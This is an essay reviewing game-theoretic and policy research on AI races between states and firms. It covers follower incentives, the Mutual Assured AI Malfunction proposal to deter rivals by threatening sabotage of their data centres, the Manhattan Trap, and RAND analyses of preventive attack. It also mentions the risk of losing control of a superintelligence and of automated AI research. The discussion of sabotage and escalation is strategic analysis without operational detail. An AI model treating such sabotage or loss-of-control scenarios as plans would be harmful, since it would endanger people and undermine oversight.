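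A follower that is catching up has more to gain from waiting. If losing means a loss of 0.8 and the follower has more than a 75% chance of winning safely by waiting, its expected loss from waiting is less than 0.2, and deploying now is no longer worth the gamble. The threshold is high because a failed deployment does no harm in this example, and the follower can still wait afterward. If failure exposed its secrets or used up scarce computer chips, the follower would wait even with a lower chance of winning safely later.

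The full model has a similar pattern. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a follower is most likely to cut corners when enmity is high and it already has a real chance of winning. If it then draws level, it can achieve the same performance more safely, and the danger to both states falls. When enmity is moderate or the follower is weak, it holds back until it has caught up, so the danger rises as the gap closes. *Racing to the Precipice* also finds that danger rises as the gap closes, which conflicts with the fall in danger in the first case. The results differ because a follower in the later model learns to use the technology more safely as it catches up.

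A reckless follower may also push the leader to deploy early, to end the race before the follower causes a disaster. This situation resembles a preemption game, and Stafford and colleagues compare the leader's pressure to act early with the motives for preventive attack.

Making the technology safer can also backfire. In one of their examples, with fairly low enmity, the follower holds back if deploying its most powerful version carries a disaster risk of about 17% to 20%. Below 17%, both sides deploy their most powerful versions at every stage of the race. Safety research that cut the risk from 18% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely. Further cuts would eventually undo this increase, since both sides would already be deploying at every stage. These results assume the two sides settle on the least dangerous equilibrium available, but they may settle on a more dangerous one.

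*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers limited support for the idea that followers act recklessly. In the experiment, pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and gave a larger immediate payoff, but it built up a risk that reached 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. People who fell behind chose it more often, and those ahead chose it less often. The researchers found this pattern in an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated. The risk also fell only on the person who took it, so the experiment is a poor guide to how people treat a danger they share with a rival.

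### When a leader can persuade a follower not to compete

A leader worried about a reckless follower might prefer to offer it something to stay out of the race. In *The IAEA Solution*, another preliminary working paper, Stafford and Trager (2022) model such an offer. Two states make discoveries in basic AI, and each discovery brings a steady benefit. At some unknown point, a further discovery produces "transformative AI", which rewards the first state to reach it and harms the other. Research costs money and can cause accidents that hurt both states.

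A follower that is far enough behind may give up without any offer, but only if the benefits of basic research are small. In one example, a period of research costs the follower 1, plus 0.25 in expected accident costs, and has a 40% chance of yielding a discovery worth 0.45 in every later period. At the example's discount factor of 0.95, that chance is worth about 3.4, so the follower should keep researching even if it has no hope of reaching transformative AI first.

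To stop it, the leader can offer to share an older discovery each time it makes a new one. The follower does no research of its own and the gap stays constant. In the same example the size of the gap decides whether they can agree:

- At a gap of one discovery, the follower refuses because it has a good chance of winning.
- At a gap of two, both sides accept.
- At a gap of three or more, the leader refuses because the follower is no longer much of a threat.

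A catching-up developer would therefore have to make the deal before it got too close. If losing the race were much less bad for the follower, the follower would accept the deal whatever the gap, but the leader would always refuse it, because it would no longer fear a race enough.

Paying the follower to stay out of the race is often less reliable than sharing technology with it. If the leader pays money and keeps its discoveries, the gap grows until the follower can no longer return to the race, and the leader can then stop paying. A follower that foresees this won't accept the first payment. Sharing technology keeps the follower able to return, and that threat gives the leader a reason to keep its word. Stafford and Trager compare the arrangement with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that gave up nuclear weapons could receive help with civilian nuclear power. They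 find that a deal can sometimes survive even if one side can't check whether the other is complying, but not if secret research would give the follower a good enough chance of winning.

### Firms that race even when winning is bad

A follower may also have several rivals. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts a larger share into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Beyond a critical number of firms, each one races even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

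An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, whoever builds it, with a payoff of −10 for every firm. Otherwise it is worth 1 to the firm that builds it first. The winner's expected payoff is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10, or −1.2. A firm that stays out while others race expects −2, because it faces the same risk of catastrophe with no chance of winning. If joining gives it a one-in-three chance of winning and doesn't change the danger, its expected payoff rises to about −1.7. It therefore joins, although every firm would be better off if nobody raced.

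The same reasoning applies to a follower that has some chance of winning and can join cheaply, unless its entry would make the race much more dangerous or it could persuade the others to stop. In *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a University of Chicago article about the model, the researchers say that a firm can sometimes gain by convincingly committing to go slower, because its competitors should then slow down too. This may give a follower a reason to hold back, but presumably only if its rivals had been speeding up partly in response to it.

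In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. When there are few, extra resources can make AGI safer, because firms spend some of them on precautions. Denying developers chips or money could therefore make AGI safer in a crowded industry but more dangerous in one with two or three serious competitors.

### What a valuable second place changes

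A firm that reaches AGI second might still sell a cheaper version, and a state that comes second might keep its security and most of its trade. This second prize can keep a follower in the race only if the follower has to compete to receive it.

Suppose winning is worth 1, the follower has a 10% chance of winning, and staying in the race costs 0.2. Without a second prize, it should drop out. A second prize of 0.3 changes its choice in one of two ways:

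| | No second prize | 0.3 for a loser that stays in | 0.3 for the loser either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of staying in | −0.1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Value of dropping out | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

A second prize keeps the follower in the race if it can earn the prize only by building its own AI, as with the steady benefits of basic research in Stafford and Trager's model. But the prize encourages the follower to stop if it would share in the leader's success anyway. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team gets 1 − *e* when a rival's AI works, so a lower *e* means a larger prize of this kind.

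In either case, a second prize makes cutting corners less attractive, because an accident would destroy it. Suppose winning is worth 1, and the follower can raise its chance of winning from 10% to 20% by accepting a 5% risk of a disaster that leaves both sides with nothing. If coming second is worth nothing, the follower should take the gamble, since its expected winnings rise from 0.10 to 0.19. If coming second is worth more than about 0.64, it should decline. The second prize has to be fairly large because the risk in this example is small compared with the gain in the chance of winning.

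A follower that expects a valuable prize for second place has reason to keep developing but less reason to hurry, as long as the leader can't take that prize away.

### What the models leave out

In most of these models, the race ends as soon as one side succeeds, so the follower has no chance to copy the winning system. Each side in the models also knows how much the other dislikes losing. In practice, a leader may think a follower is more hostile than it is and take risks to stay ahead, even when the follower would have been content with second place.

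These models' most important omission is the option to attack. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a rival may attack to prevent a shift in power, but they study the dangers of the technology itself. In the other models, a follower that can't win must give up, take a reckless gamble or accept a deal.

In these models, a distant follower often makes a race safer because it stops competing, but it still cares who wins. If it could also sabotage the leader, this situation, which looks the safest in the models, might become dangerous. If losing would lower the follower's utility by 0.8 and sabotage has a 30% chance of preventing that loss, sabotage is worth trying whenever its expected harm to the follower, including from retaliation, is below 0.24. As the follower gets close, its motive to attack fades and the leader's grows, but the leader in these models can only speed up, take more risks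 or share its technology.

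## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: sabotage as a follower's threat

The race models leave out sabotage, but the best-known proposal for keeping the peace between AI powers depends on it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states can threaten to disable a rival's AI projects to stop it from using superintelligence to dominate them. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither of two nuclear powers dares to attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

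### From survival to sabotage

MAIM's argument is that a rival in control of a superintelligence might invent weapons that overcome nuclear deterrence, leaving other states at its mercy. If the rival loses control, the AI could endanger every state, including the one that built it. A follower therefore has reason to fear the leader's project without knowing how good its engineers are. Promises from the leader are unlikely to reassure it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

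Hendrycks and colleagues also claim that AI projects are easy to disrupt. The leading developers need data centres that cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A leader could fix some of these weaknesses, but only by spending time and money it would rather put into better AI.

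If both claims are true, states that fear for their survival will threaten to disrupt a rival's project, the rival will know they can do it, and nobody will dare to bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is already the default situation and needs no treaty. Their main objection to an American Manhattan Project for AI is that rival states would easily find and sabotage it.

"Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that states make the standoff safer by agreeing on an escalation ladder, a series of responses that starts with spying, goes on to covert sabotage and ends with open attacks on data centres. A state would escalate only as far as it had to, which would give its rival time to back down. The paper also recommends that states build data centres far from cities, let each other inspect them and avoid protecting them so well that sabotage becomes impossible.

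MAIM is both a prediction and a recommendation, and critics mostly attack the prediction. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three steps, taking the United States as the leader and China as the follower. He thinks there is a 70% chance that China will expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he sees a 60% chance that its sabotage will delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens too, he sees a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three steps hold. The numbers are one researcher's guesses, but they show that MAIM could easily fail even if each step is more likely than not.

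### Seeing the red line

In his critique *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute writes that deterrence requires one side to communicate a red line clearly and make a credible threat to impose a cost if the other side crosses it. In nuclear deterrence the line is obvious, because nobody can mistake a nuclear attack for anything else. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that AI has no such line. The leader can advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. It might also hide its data centres or spread its computing over many sites, and even a follower that could see everything might misjudge what the leader's AI could do.

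Hendrycks and Khoja reply that there is a usable red line, an "intelligence recursion" in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and each generation designs the next. They add that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals haven't said how destructive it would have to be, but no rival has taken down the American power grid.

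A recursion is a better red line than "AGI", which has no agreed definition, but it would be easy to recognise only if it started suddenly. Rendall and colleagues (October 2026) think its early stages have arguably begun, because AI coding agents now do so much of the engineering. If they are right, a follower would have to decide how much automation is too much, and the leader could always automate slightly more.

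The critics disagree about how quickly superintelligence would arrive. Abecassis argues that a recursion could produce it within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years, and that if progress were faster, states could use inspections to enforce an earlier red line. Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, predicts that superintelligence will emerge from many small steps and arrive in some fields long before others, so no single moment will justify an attack. MAIM works best when progress is fast enough to frighten the follower but slow enough for it to act.

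A follower could also wrongly conclude that the leader has started a recursion. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it has. The follower's spies would report a real recursion 80% of the time, but would also report one 20% of the time when there was none. If they report one, the chance that it is real is only about 31%, so an attack would probably be a mistake. If inspections cut the rate of false reports from 20% to 2%, the chance that a reported recursion is real rises to about 82%.

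In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on the proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) feared that this uncertainty would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the danger comes from racing to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They are partly right, since a frightened follower might strike early even without MAIM. But Mazarr points out that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. The nuclear peace lasted because neither side could gain by striking first, while MAIM requires both sides to be able and willing to strike first. Practising for such a strike would surely make each side more suspicious of the other.

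### How much time sabotage buys

A leader may not change its behaviour even if it believes the threat of sabotage. Rehman and colleagues argue that a leader which stops its project to avoid sabotage loses about as much as one which continues and is sabotaged, because either way it loses the project. It might as well carry on in the hope that no attack comes. If it reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks, it may also be able to prevent an attack, which gives it a reason to go faster.

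Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even if it didn't stop such a leader. The leader would have to pay for protection, which would leave it less to spend on research. It might choose safer methods if its rivals tied their threats to the most dangerous ones. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know what it intended. This is a reasonable defence of a weaker claim than the original, which was that no power would dare to try. Hendrycks and Khoja still believe that in practice a leader expecting such a response would not bid for dominance.

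It is also unclear how much damage sabotage would do. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a leader can rebuild a data centre or move its work elsewhere. Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja's case is stronger in the near future, while much of the computing power is in a few very large buildings and the chips are hard to replace.

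For a follower that wants to catch up, even successful sabotage may achieve little. In 2025, Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States. If sabotage delayed the leader by six months, such a follower would draw level, as long as it could keep working undisturbed. But the leader would have strong reason to retaliate. If its retaliation also delayed the follower by six months, the original gap would return, and both sides would have spent half a year repairing the damage.

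The time lost to sabotage could still be useful if the two sides used it to make AI safer or to negotiate. Delaney thinks China would probably provoke the United States to escalate if it sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own, and that a deal would be more likely if China paired the sabotage with an offer to limit its own AI. Sabotage is therefore a poor way to overtake the leader, but it might make everyone slow down.

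### Keeping retaliation limited

Wildeford and Delaney doubt the escalation ladder's assumption that the two sides can exchange small attacks without starting a large war. They cite the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the United States declared that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might decide they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

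Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same threat to show that vague red lines can deter, but their example supports the critics at least as much as it supports MAIM. If the threat has protected the American power grid, it might also protect American data centres, and so deter the sabotage on which MAIM depends.

Another dispute is over whether the victim of sabotage would know who was responsible. MAD worked partly because each side would know who had attacked it, and Wildeford and Delaney say that the saboteur of an AI project would be much harder to identify. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on identifying the saboteur. They argue that a follower would sabotage a project because the project threatened it, not in revenge for an attack, and that a leader can fear sabotage without knowing who might carry it out. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

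Their reply fits badly with another part of their proposal. They say that if other communication fails, a follower can use an early attack to show the leader that it has crossed a red line. This works only if the leader knows who attacked it and why. A follower that hides its involvement may escape retaliation, but the leader may take the damage for an accident or blame someone else. Admitting to the attack makes the message clear, but it also lets the leader know whom to punish. The comparison with Iran doesn't resolve this, because the United States was far stronger than Iran and Iran had no nuclear weapons.

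Sabotage would also break strong norms. Today most people regard training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as governments understand what is at stake, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, especially if their leaders think of superintelligence as science fiction.

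But Rendall and colleagues don't rule it out. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might do so again if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. A war could also start over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Once the two countries were fighting, an attack on data centres would seem much less extreme.

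### Why a gaining follower might not carry out the threat

A follower that is catching up has more to lose by attempting sabotage than one with no hope of winning. In the earlier example, sabotage was worth trying if its expected harm was below 0.24, but that assumed the follower was sure to lose otherwise. If the follower thinks it has only a 25% chance of losing, the limit falls to 0.06. It would then be foolish to sabotage a nuclear-armed leader unless it was almost certain to get away with it.

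Delaney reaches a similar conclusion about China. If China expects to follow closely behind the United States, or to steal the best American models, it has no need to attack, because the United States would never gain a decisive advantage. He adds that China's shortage of computing power might leave it behind even with the same models. Russia may have more reason to turn to sabotage because it can't otherwise compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country in Russia's position might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' AI.

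MAIM's defenders reply that a recursion could make even a small gap overwhelming, so a follower that waited for proof might act too late. Much of the disagreement about MAIM is therefore about whether a follower that is catching up can expect to keep catching up. Mazarr reports that most accounts of official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which China is not approaching a moment of profound disadvantage. If those accounts are accurate, China is unlikely to carry out the threat of sabotage soon, but its leaders could change their minds quickly.

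Under MAIM, a follower that caught up and then tried to pull ahead would also be bidding for dominance, so the former leader would have reason to sabotage it. If the regime worked as intended, a follower could safely catch up but would run a serious risk by trying to overtake.

A leader doesn't have to accept this arrangement. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States protects its data centres, hides its progress and promises massive retaliation for any attack. China would then know that it was about to lose its ability to sabotage American AI, and might attack while it still could. This is why Hendrycks and colleagues want both sides to stay vulnerable. But weak protection has a serious drawback for a leader, because it also makes its work easier to steal.

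Instead of MAIM, Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while both keep investing and make their data centres and infrastructure harder to attack. This would appeal to a follower that is closing the gap, because it could keep catching up without fear of sabotage. But the follower would have to believe the leader's promise, and Mazarr admits that a promise would not be enough on its own. The leader would be agreeing not to interfere while its advantage shrank.

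### The Manhattan Trap

Three months before MAIM appeared, Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also warned that a race to superintelligence could provoke an attack. They accept for the sake of argument what supporters of a race believe, that superintelligence would give the first state to develop it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. They argue that if these beliefs are true, states should not race at all.

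If superintelligence really were so powerful, an American project to build it would look like a mortal threat to China and Russia, and they might attack it. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war:

- Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no need to race either.
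- It might keep its project secret, which is unlikely for something that needs so much energy, equipment and staff.
- Its rivals might believe that they could win, and so prefer competing to fighting.

The last case is a developer that is catching up, but a race that close leaves the leader no spare time for safety. Katzke and Futerman find the same problem with espionage. The leader gains little by racing if rivals can steal its work, and rivals who can't steal it may attack instead.

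They describe two further dangers. A state could win the race and then lose control of its superintelligence. This is most likely if AI improves suddenly, as it would have to for the state to gain a decisive advantage. If the state kept control, the few people in charge would have enough power to overthrow their own democracy.

### A prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma

People who think a race is inevitable often treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which, whatever one side does, the other does better by racing. Each cell in the tables below gives country A's payoff, then country B's. The numbers in the first table are invented.

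| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| A races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 12 by racing and only 10 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. A therefore races in both cases, and so does B. They end up with 1 each, although they could have had 10 each if both had held back.

Katzke and Futerman think that superintelligence is a trust dilemma, for which they give these payoffs:

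| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only change is that racing alone is now worth 2, because the winner would face war, loss of control and the collapse of its own political system. If B holds back, A does best by holding back too. A would race only if it expected B to race.

In a trust dilemma, each side needs some confidence that the other will hold back, but not certainty. With these payoffs, A should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that B will do the same. Inspections could therefore be useful even if they missed a lot. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, even knowing for certain that B was holding back would not help, because A would take advantage of it.

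Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a lack of trust could start a race that nobody wants. Suppose the United States thinks that developing superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will develop superintelligence instead, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. If inspections convinced it that the chance was only 5%, it would do better to hold back.

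Whether superintelligence is a trust dilemma depends on how dangerous governments think winning is. Suppose winning alone is worth 12 if the AI stays under control and nothing if it doesn't. A government that puts the risk of losing control at 10% values racing alone at 10.8, so it faces a prisoner's dilemma. A government that puts the risk at 20% values it at 9.6 and faces a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, and argue that war and political collapse add to the danger. An optimistic government could still want to race after reading their argument.

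A threat of sabotage could change such a government's mind. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose that successful sabotage would reduce the payoff of racing alone from 12 to 1. If sabotage had more than about an 18% chance of success, racing alone would be worth less than holding back, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a trust dilemma. This may be the best argument for MAIM, because the threat would not need to be nearly as reliable as nuclear retaliation. But the other side would still have to be willing to carry out the threat, and the calculation leaves out the risk of a wider war.

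Katzke and Futerman expect an agreement to need little enforcement, because leaders who understood the danger would comply for fear of a conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja think that states would never trust a voluntary halt and must first be able to sabotage any state that cheats. Both pairs want inspections. Katzke and Futerman would limit these to superintelligence projects, which should be easier than other AI work to distinguish from ordinary business. That limit would suit a catching-up developer, since it could keep closing the gap in other AI work.

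### The triple risk of a race

Rendall and colleagues combine these arguments. They say that a country that races to superintelligence could lose to its rival, start a war or lose control of the AI, and that international relations scholars have mostly ignored the third risk. The risks affect each other. For example, leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a war over it, but also less likely to guard against losing control.

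Rendall and colleagues also criticise Aschenbrenner's argument that the United States should build up a healthy lead and then use some of it for safety. They say this plan depends on China letting the United States get that far without attacking. It also depends on the American government wanting to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of this in the Trump administration.

They doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, at least judging by its public statements and actions. They think most of the talk of a race comes from the United States, but that China might feel forced to join if Americans keep insisting on it. A leader could thus turn a follower content to stay behind into a real competitor.

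Their most practical suggestion is to share safety research. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which help prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it did not want Soviet weapons used without orders. An AI leader has a similar interest in keeping its rivals' systems under control, and a follower would have good reason to use the help. The leader would have to choose carefully what to share, since some techniques that make AI easier to control also make it more useful and could help the follower catch up.

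## RAND's assessment of preventive attack on AI projects

In MAIM, the threats come mainly from the follower and are aimed at the leader's project. In a RAND paper, Burdette and Demelash asked more generally whether progress towards AGI could tempt a state to start a war. They think the probability is low, but they find that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's. If they are right, a catching-up developer should worry more about being attacked than about whether to attack.

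### Four variables

Burdette and Demelash look at AGI as a political problem and leave the technical questions aside. They take rapid progress as given and ask what would make a leader choose force. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, quotes their four variables:

- the shift in the balance of power that the state expects, including how fast it will come and how long it will last
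- how well the available kinds of attack would work
- what those attacks would cost
- whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable, either as a war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger

The first three also appear, in some form, in Fearon's model of war, but in that model a state that grows stronger always uses its strength to demand more. Burdette and Demelash treat this as something leaders may or may not believe about a particular rival. For example, American officials explored an attack on China's nuclear sites in the 1960s but had not considered attacking Britain's a decade earlier.

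To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a follower thinks that a leader with AGI could do it harm worth 1. An attack has a 40% chance of preventing this but would bring the follower expected harm of 0.15, mostly from retaliation. If the follower thinks there is a 50% chance that the leader would use its power against it, attacking prevents expected harm of 0.4 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.2, which is more than the attack would bring. If it puts that chance at 30%, attacking prevents only 0.12 and isn't worthwhile. Even if the follower's estimate stayed at 50%, the leader could reduce the harm prevented to 0.12 by protecting its project well enough to cut the attack's chance of success from 40% to 24%. A state therefore needs several beliefs at once before it has a reason to attack, which helps explain why preventive wars are rare.

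According to Burdette and Demelash, an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages. The danger is greater if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for the first state to build AGI. Clark adds that if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to fear a permanent disadvantage. A six-month gap would then matter very little, because hardly anything would change in that time.

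### Preventing a monopoly or preserving one

Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios for how a preventive war might begin, and compare attacks meant to prevent a monopoly on AGI with attacks meant to preserve one. In the first kind, a state attacks because it expects a rival to get AGI first and keep it. In the second, a state that already has AGI attacks a follower about to get it too. They find that the second kind is relatively more likely, although neither is likely, and *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, another version of the paper, reports the same result.

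The four variables suggest why. A follower that attacks to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast, since nobody yet knows what AGI can do. A state that already has AGI has seen what it can do and knows what it would lose by sharing it. That state would also probably attack fewer facilities than it has itself, perhaps with new cyberweapons that AGI had helped design. It would have less to fear from conventional retaliation.

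A state with a monopoly also has reasons not to attack. It can try to stay ahead by working faster, which is much safer than bombing a rival. If the rival has nuclear weapons, even a small attack could end in disaster. The leading state is also less desperate than one that is about to lose everything, and desperation has led states into wars they were unlikely to win.

A smaller gap gives the leader less time to decide whether to attack. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller assumes that after AGI arrives, a country will need more than a few years to integrate it widely into its economy, armed forces and government. If so, a follower six months behind would have its own AGI long before the leader had made much military use of AGI. The leader would have to attack within those six months, using mostly the weapons it has today. A follower three years behind would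 face a better-armed leader, though one in less of a hurry. Being close behind would no longer protect a follower if AGI could speed up its own adoption enough to change the military balance within a few months.

In another chapter, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect the major powers to reach important milestones at nearly the same time. They add that a leader would be less inclined to do anything dramatic with its lead because it would be unsure how large the lead was or how long it would last. This is a reasonable guess about the recent past, but it doesn't cover a sudden breakthrough, which people worried about a monopoly fear most.

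Like Delaney, Mueller thinks China might prefer stealing American research to attacking it. As a "fast follower", China could let the Americans reach AGI first and then put the technology to better use. Its leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

### Why AGI may not end nuclear deterrence

Both kinds of preventive attack make more sense if AGI would let one great power dominate another. Fearon argues in Kreps and colleagues that it probably would not. To dominate a nuclear-armed rival, a state with AGI would have to be able to destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or stop nearly all of them from reaching its own cities. Otherwise the rival could still threaten unbearable damage, however far behind it was in technology.

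To disarm a well-prepared rival, an attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons almost simultaneously. Thousands of separate steps would have to go right. If there were just 1,000 steps, each with an independent 99.9% chance of working, the chance that all would work is only about 37%. If each step were 99.99% reliable, the chance would rise to about 90%, but the attacker would still be taking a one-in-ten risk of losing some of its cities. AGI could improve these odds, but nobody could check AGI's estimate of them with a realistic test.

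An attacker might not need to find every weapon if it could disable the rival's command system with a cyberattack. Fearon argues that the effect would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered. Nuclear powers already keep much of this equipment disconnected from outside networks, and could isolate it further.

Missile defence has a similar problem, because nuclear bombs can be delivered without missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it fears American missile defences. A desperate state could also smuggle bombs into its rival's territory in advance, as Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields. If AGI made it possible to track submarines at sea, the United States could put some of its submarines in Lake Superior,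 where enemy submarine hunters could not reach them.

Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but whose nuclear forces make it quite safe from invasion. Before nuclear weapons, the stronger side in a contest between great powers could win even if it cared less about the result. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake.

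If Fearon is right, a follower with a secure nuclear arsenal doesn't need to attack the leader's AI project to survive. It could spend the money on submarines and decoys instead. The leader would also have less reason to attack the follower, because a monopoly on AGI would be worth less to it.

Fearon's argument has limits. He accepts that AGI could help a state take territory that its rival does not consider vital, or help China disable American forces at the start of a war over Taiwan. He also accepts that a state whose arsenal seemed less secure might build more weapons, and that two frightened states in a crisis might each be tempted to strike first. He sets aside powers such as mind control because no policy could protect against them. The argument offers no reassurance to companies or to followers without nuclear weapons.

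### When leaders believe otherwise

Mueller does not dispute Fearon's technical case, but he thinks leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more than its actual capabilities. In his view, AI would cause a war only if it gave a government a motive to use force and deterrence then failed. False beliefs could contribute to both. A government that wrongly expected its rival to gain a perfect missile defence might attack while its own missiles still seemed useful. In the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that a state in that position could feel an "imperative to strike first".

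Sarah Kreps and Brundage disagree about how to make such mistakes less likely. Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI, when states know little about each other's progress, and suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage replies in effect that speed itself is the danger, because it leads companies and governments to neglect safety and security. Openness could calm a follower that has been overestimating the leader. But a follower that revealed to the leader that it was only three months from AGI might provoke the attack that Burdette and Demelash consider most likely.

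Warning governments about AGI creates a similar difficulty. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, points out that the leaders most likely to consider an attack are those who understand how powerful the technology may become. He still sees a case for informing them but thinks the finding makes the choice harder. Mueller advises a leading state not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces, particularly if its rival is already nervous. He admits governments have little control over such exaggeration, since AI companies attract investors by making large claims.

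Mueller is nonetheless fairly optimistic. Many states are hostile to each other, but wars between them are rare, and leaders usually avoid risks they know are large. He sees no clear reason for deterrence to work less well in disputes about AI, unless leaders come to believe that AI has made the world much more dangerous. That exception matters because many people in the AI industry are already telling leaders this.

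### Three ways to discourage an attack

Mueller sorts the ways to avert a preventive attack into three groups, which match three of Burdette and Demelash's variables. Denial makes an attack less likely to work, punishment means worse consequences for the attacker, and reassurance makes the future without an attack look better.

Denial includes air defences, hidden facilities, stronger buildings, better computer security and spare capacity elsewhere. Defenders have to pay for most of it in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. Denial also works badly against attacks that cost almost nothing. A cyberattack with a cost of 0.001 is worth trying even if it has only a 1% chance of preventing a loss of 0.3. Burdette and Demelash recommend spreading AI development over many protected data centres if AGI turns out to need enormous amounts of computing. RAND has since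 published a strategy called AGI Rideout, which would make the American AI industry more resilient without trying either to win the race or to slow it. This is nearly the opposite of MAIM, which depends on data centres remaining vulnerable.

Denial could slow down a catching-up developer. If it has few advanced chips, it may need to keep them together to train its best models rather than divide them among several sites. It might rely more on concealment, but a leader that discovered a secret data centre would probably suspect the worst.

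Threatening punishment costs less for a state that already has strong armed forces, but the threat is hard to make believable. Few people would doubt that the United States or China might respond with great force to the bombing of its data centres, but neither would start a nuclear war over a small act of sabotage. The other side also learns from a precise threat how much it can get away with.

Threatening to retaliate in kind may not deter an attack either. Mueller notes that a state losing the race might gladly trade its rook for its opponent's queen. A follower with a hopeless AI project has little to lose if the leader destroys that project in return, so the threat should work better against a developer that is catching up and has much more to lose. The follower can make a similar threat against the leader, which has a valuable project to protect.

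A threat of retaliation works only if the victim can tell who attacked it. A state could not bomb American data centres anonymously, but it might hide its part in a cyberattack or the murder of a researcher. Such attacks are often less damaging because they must be small enough to conceal. Mueller considers better ways to identify attackers a clear improvement because they threaten only those who attack.

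Mueller thinks a China facing decisive defeat in the race might feel as desperate as Japan did in 1941. Reassurance could include shared technology, openness about AI projects or agreements that bring continuing benefits. He thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. Reassurance can also conflict with denial, because a state can't both protect its data centres fully and leave them exposed to show that it means no harm. Given the hostility between the United States and China, he expects reassurance to work better with other countries, at least for now.

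### RAND's crisis exercises

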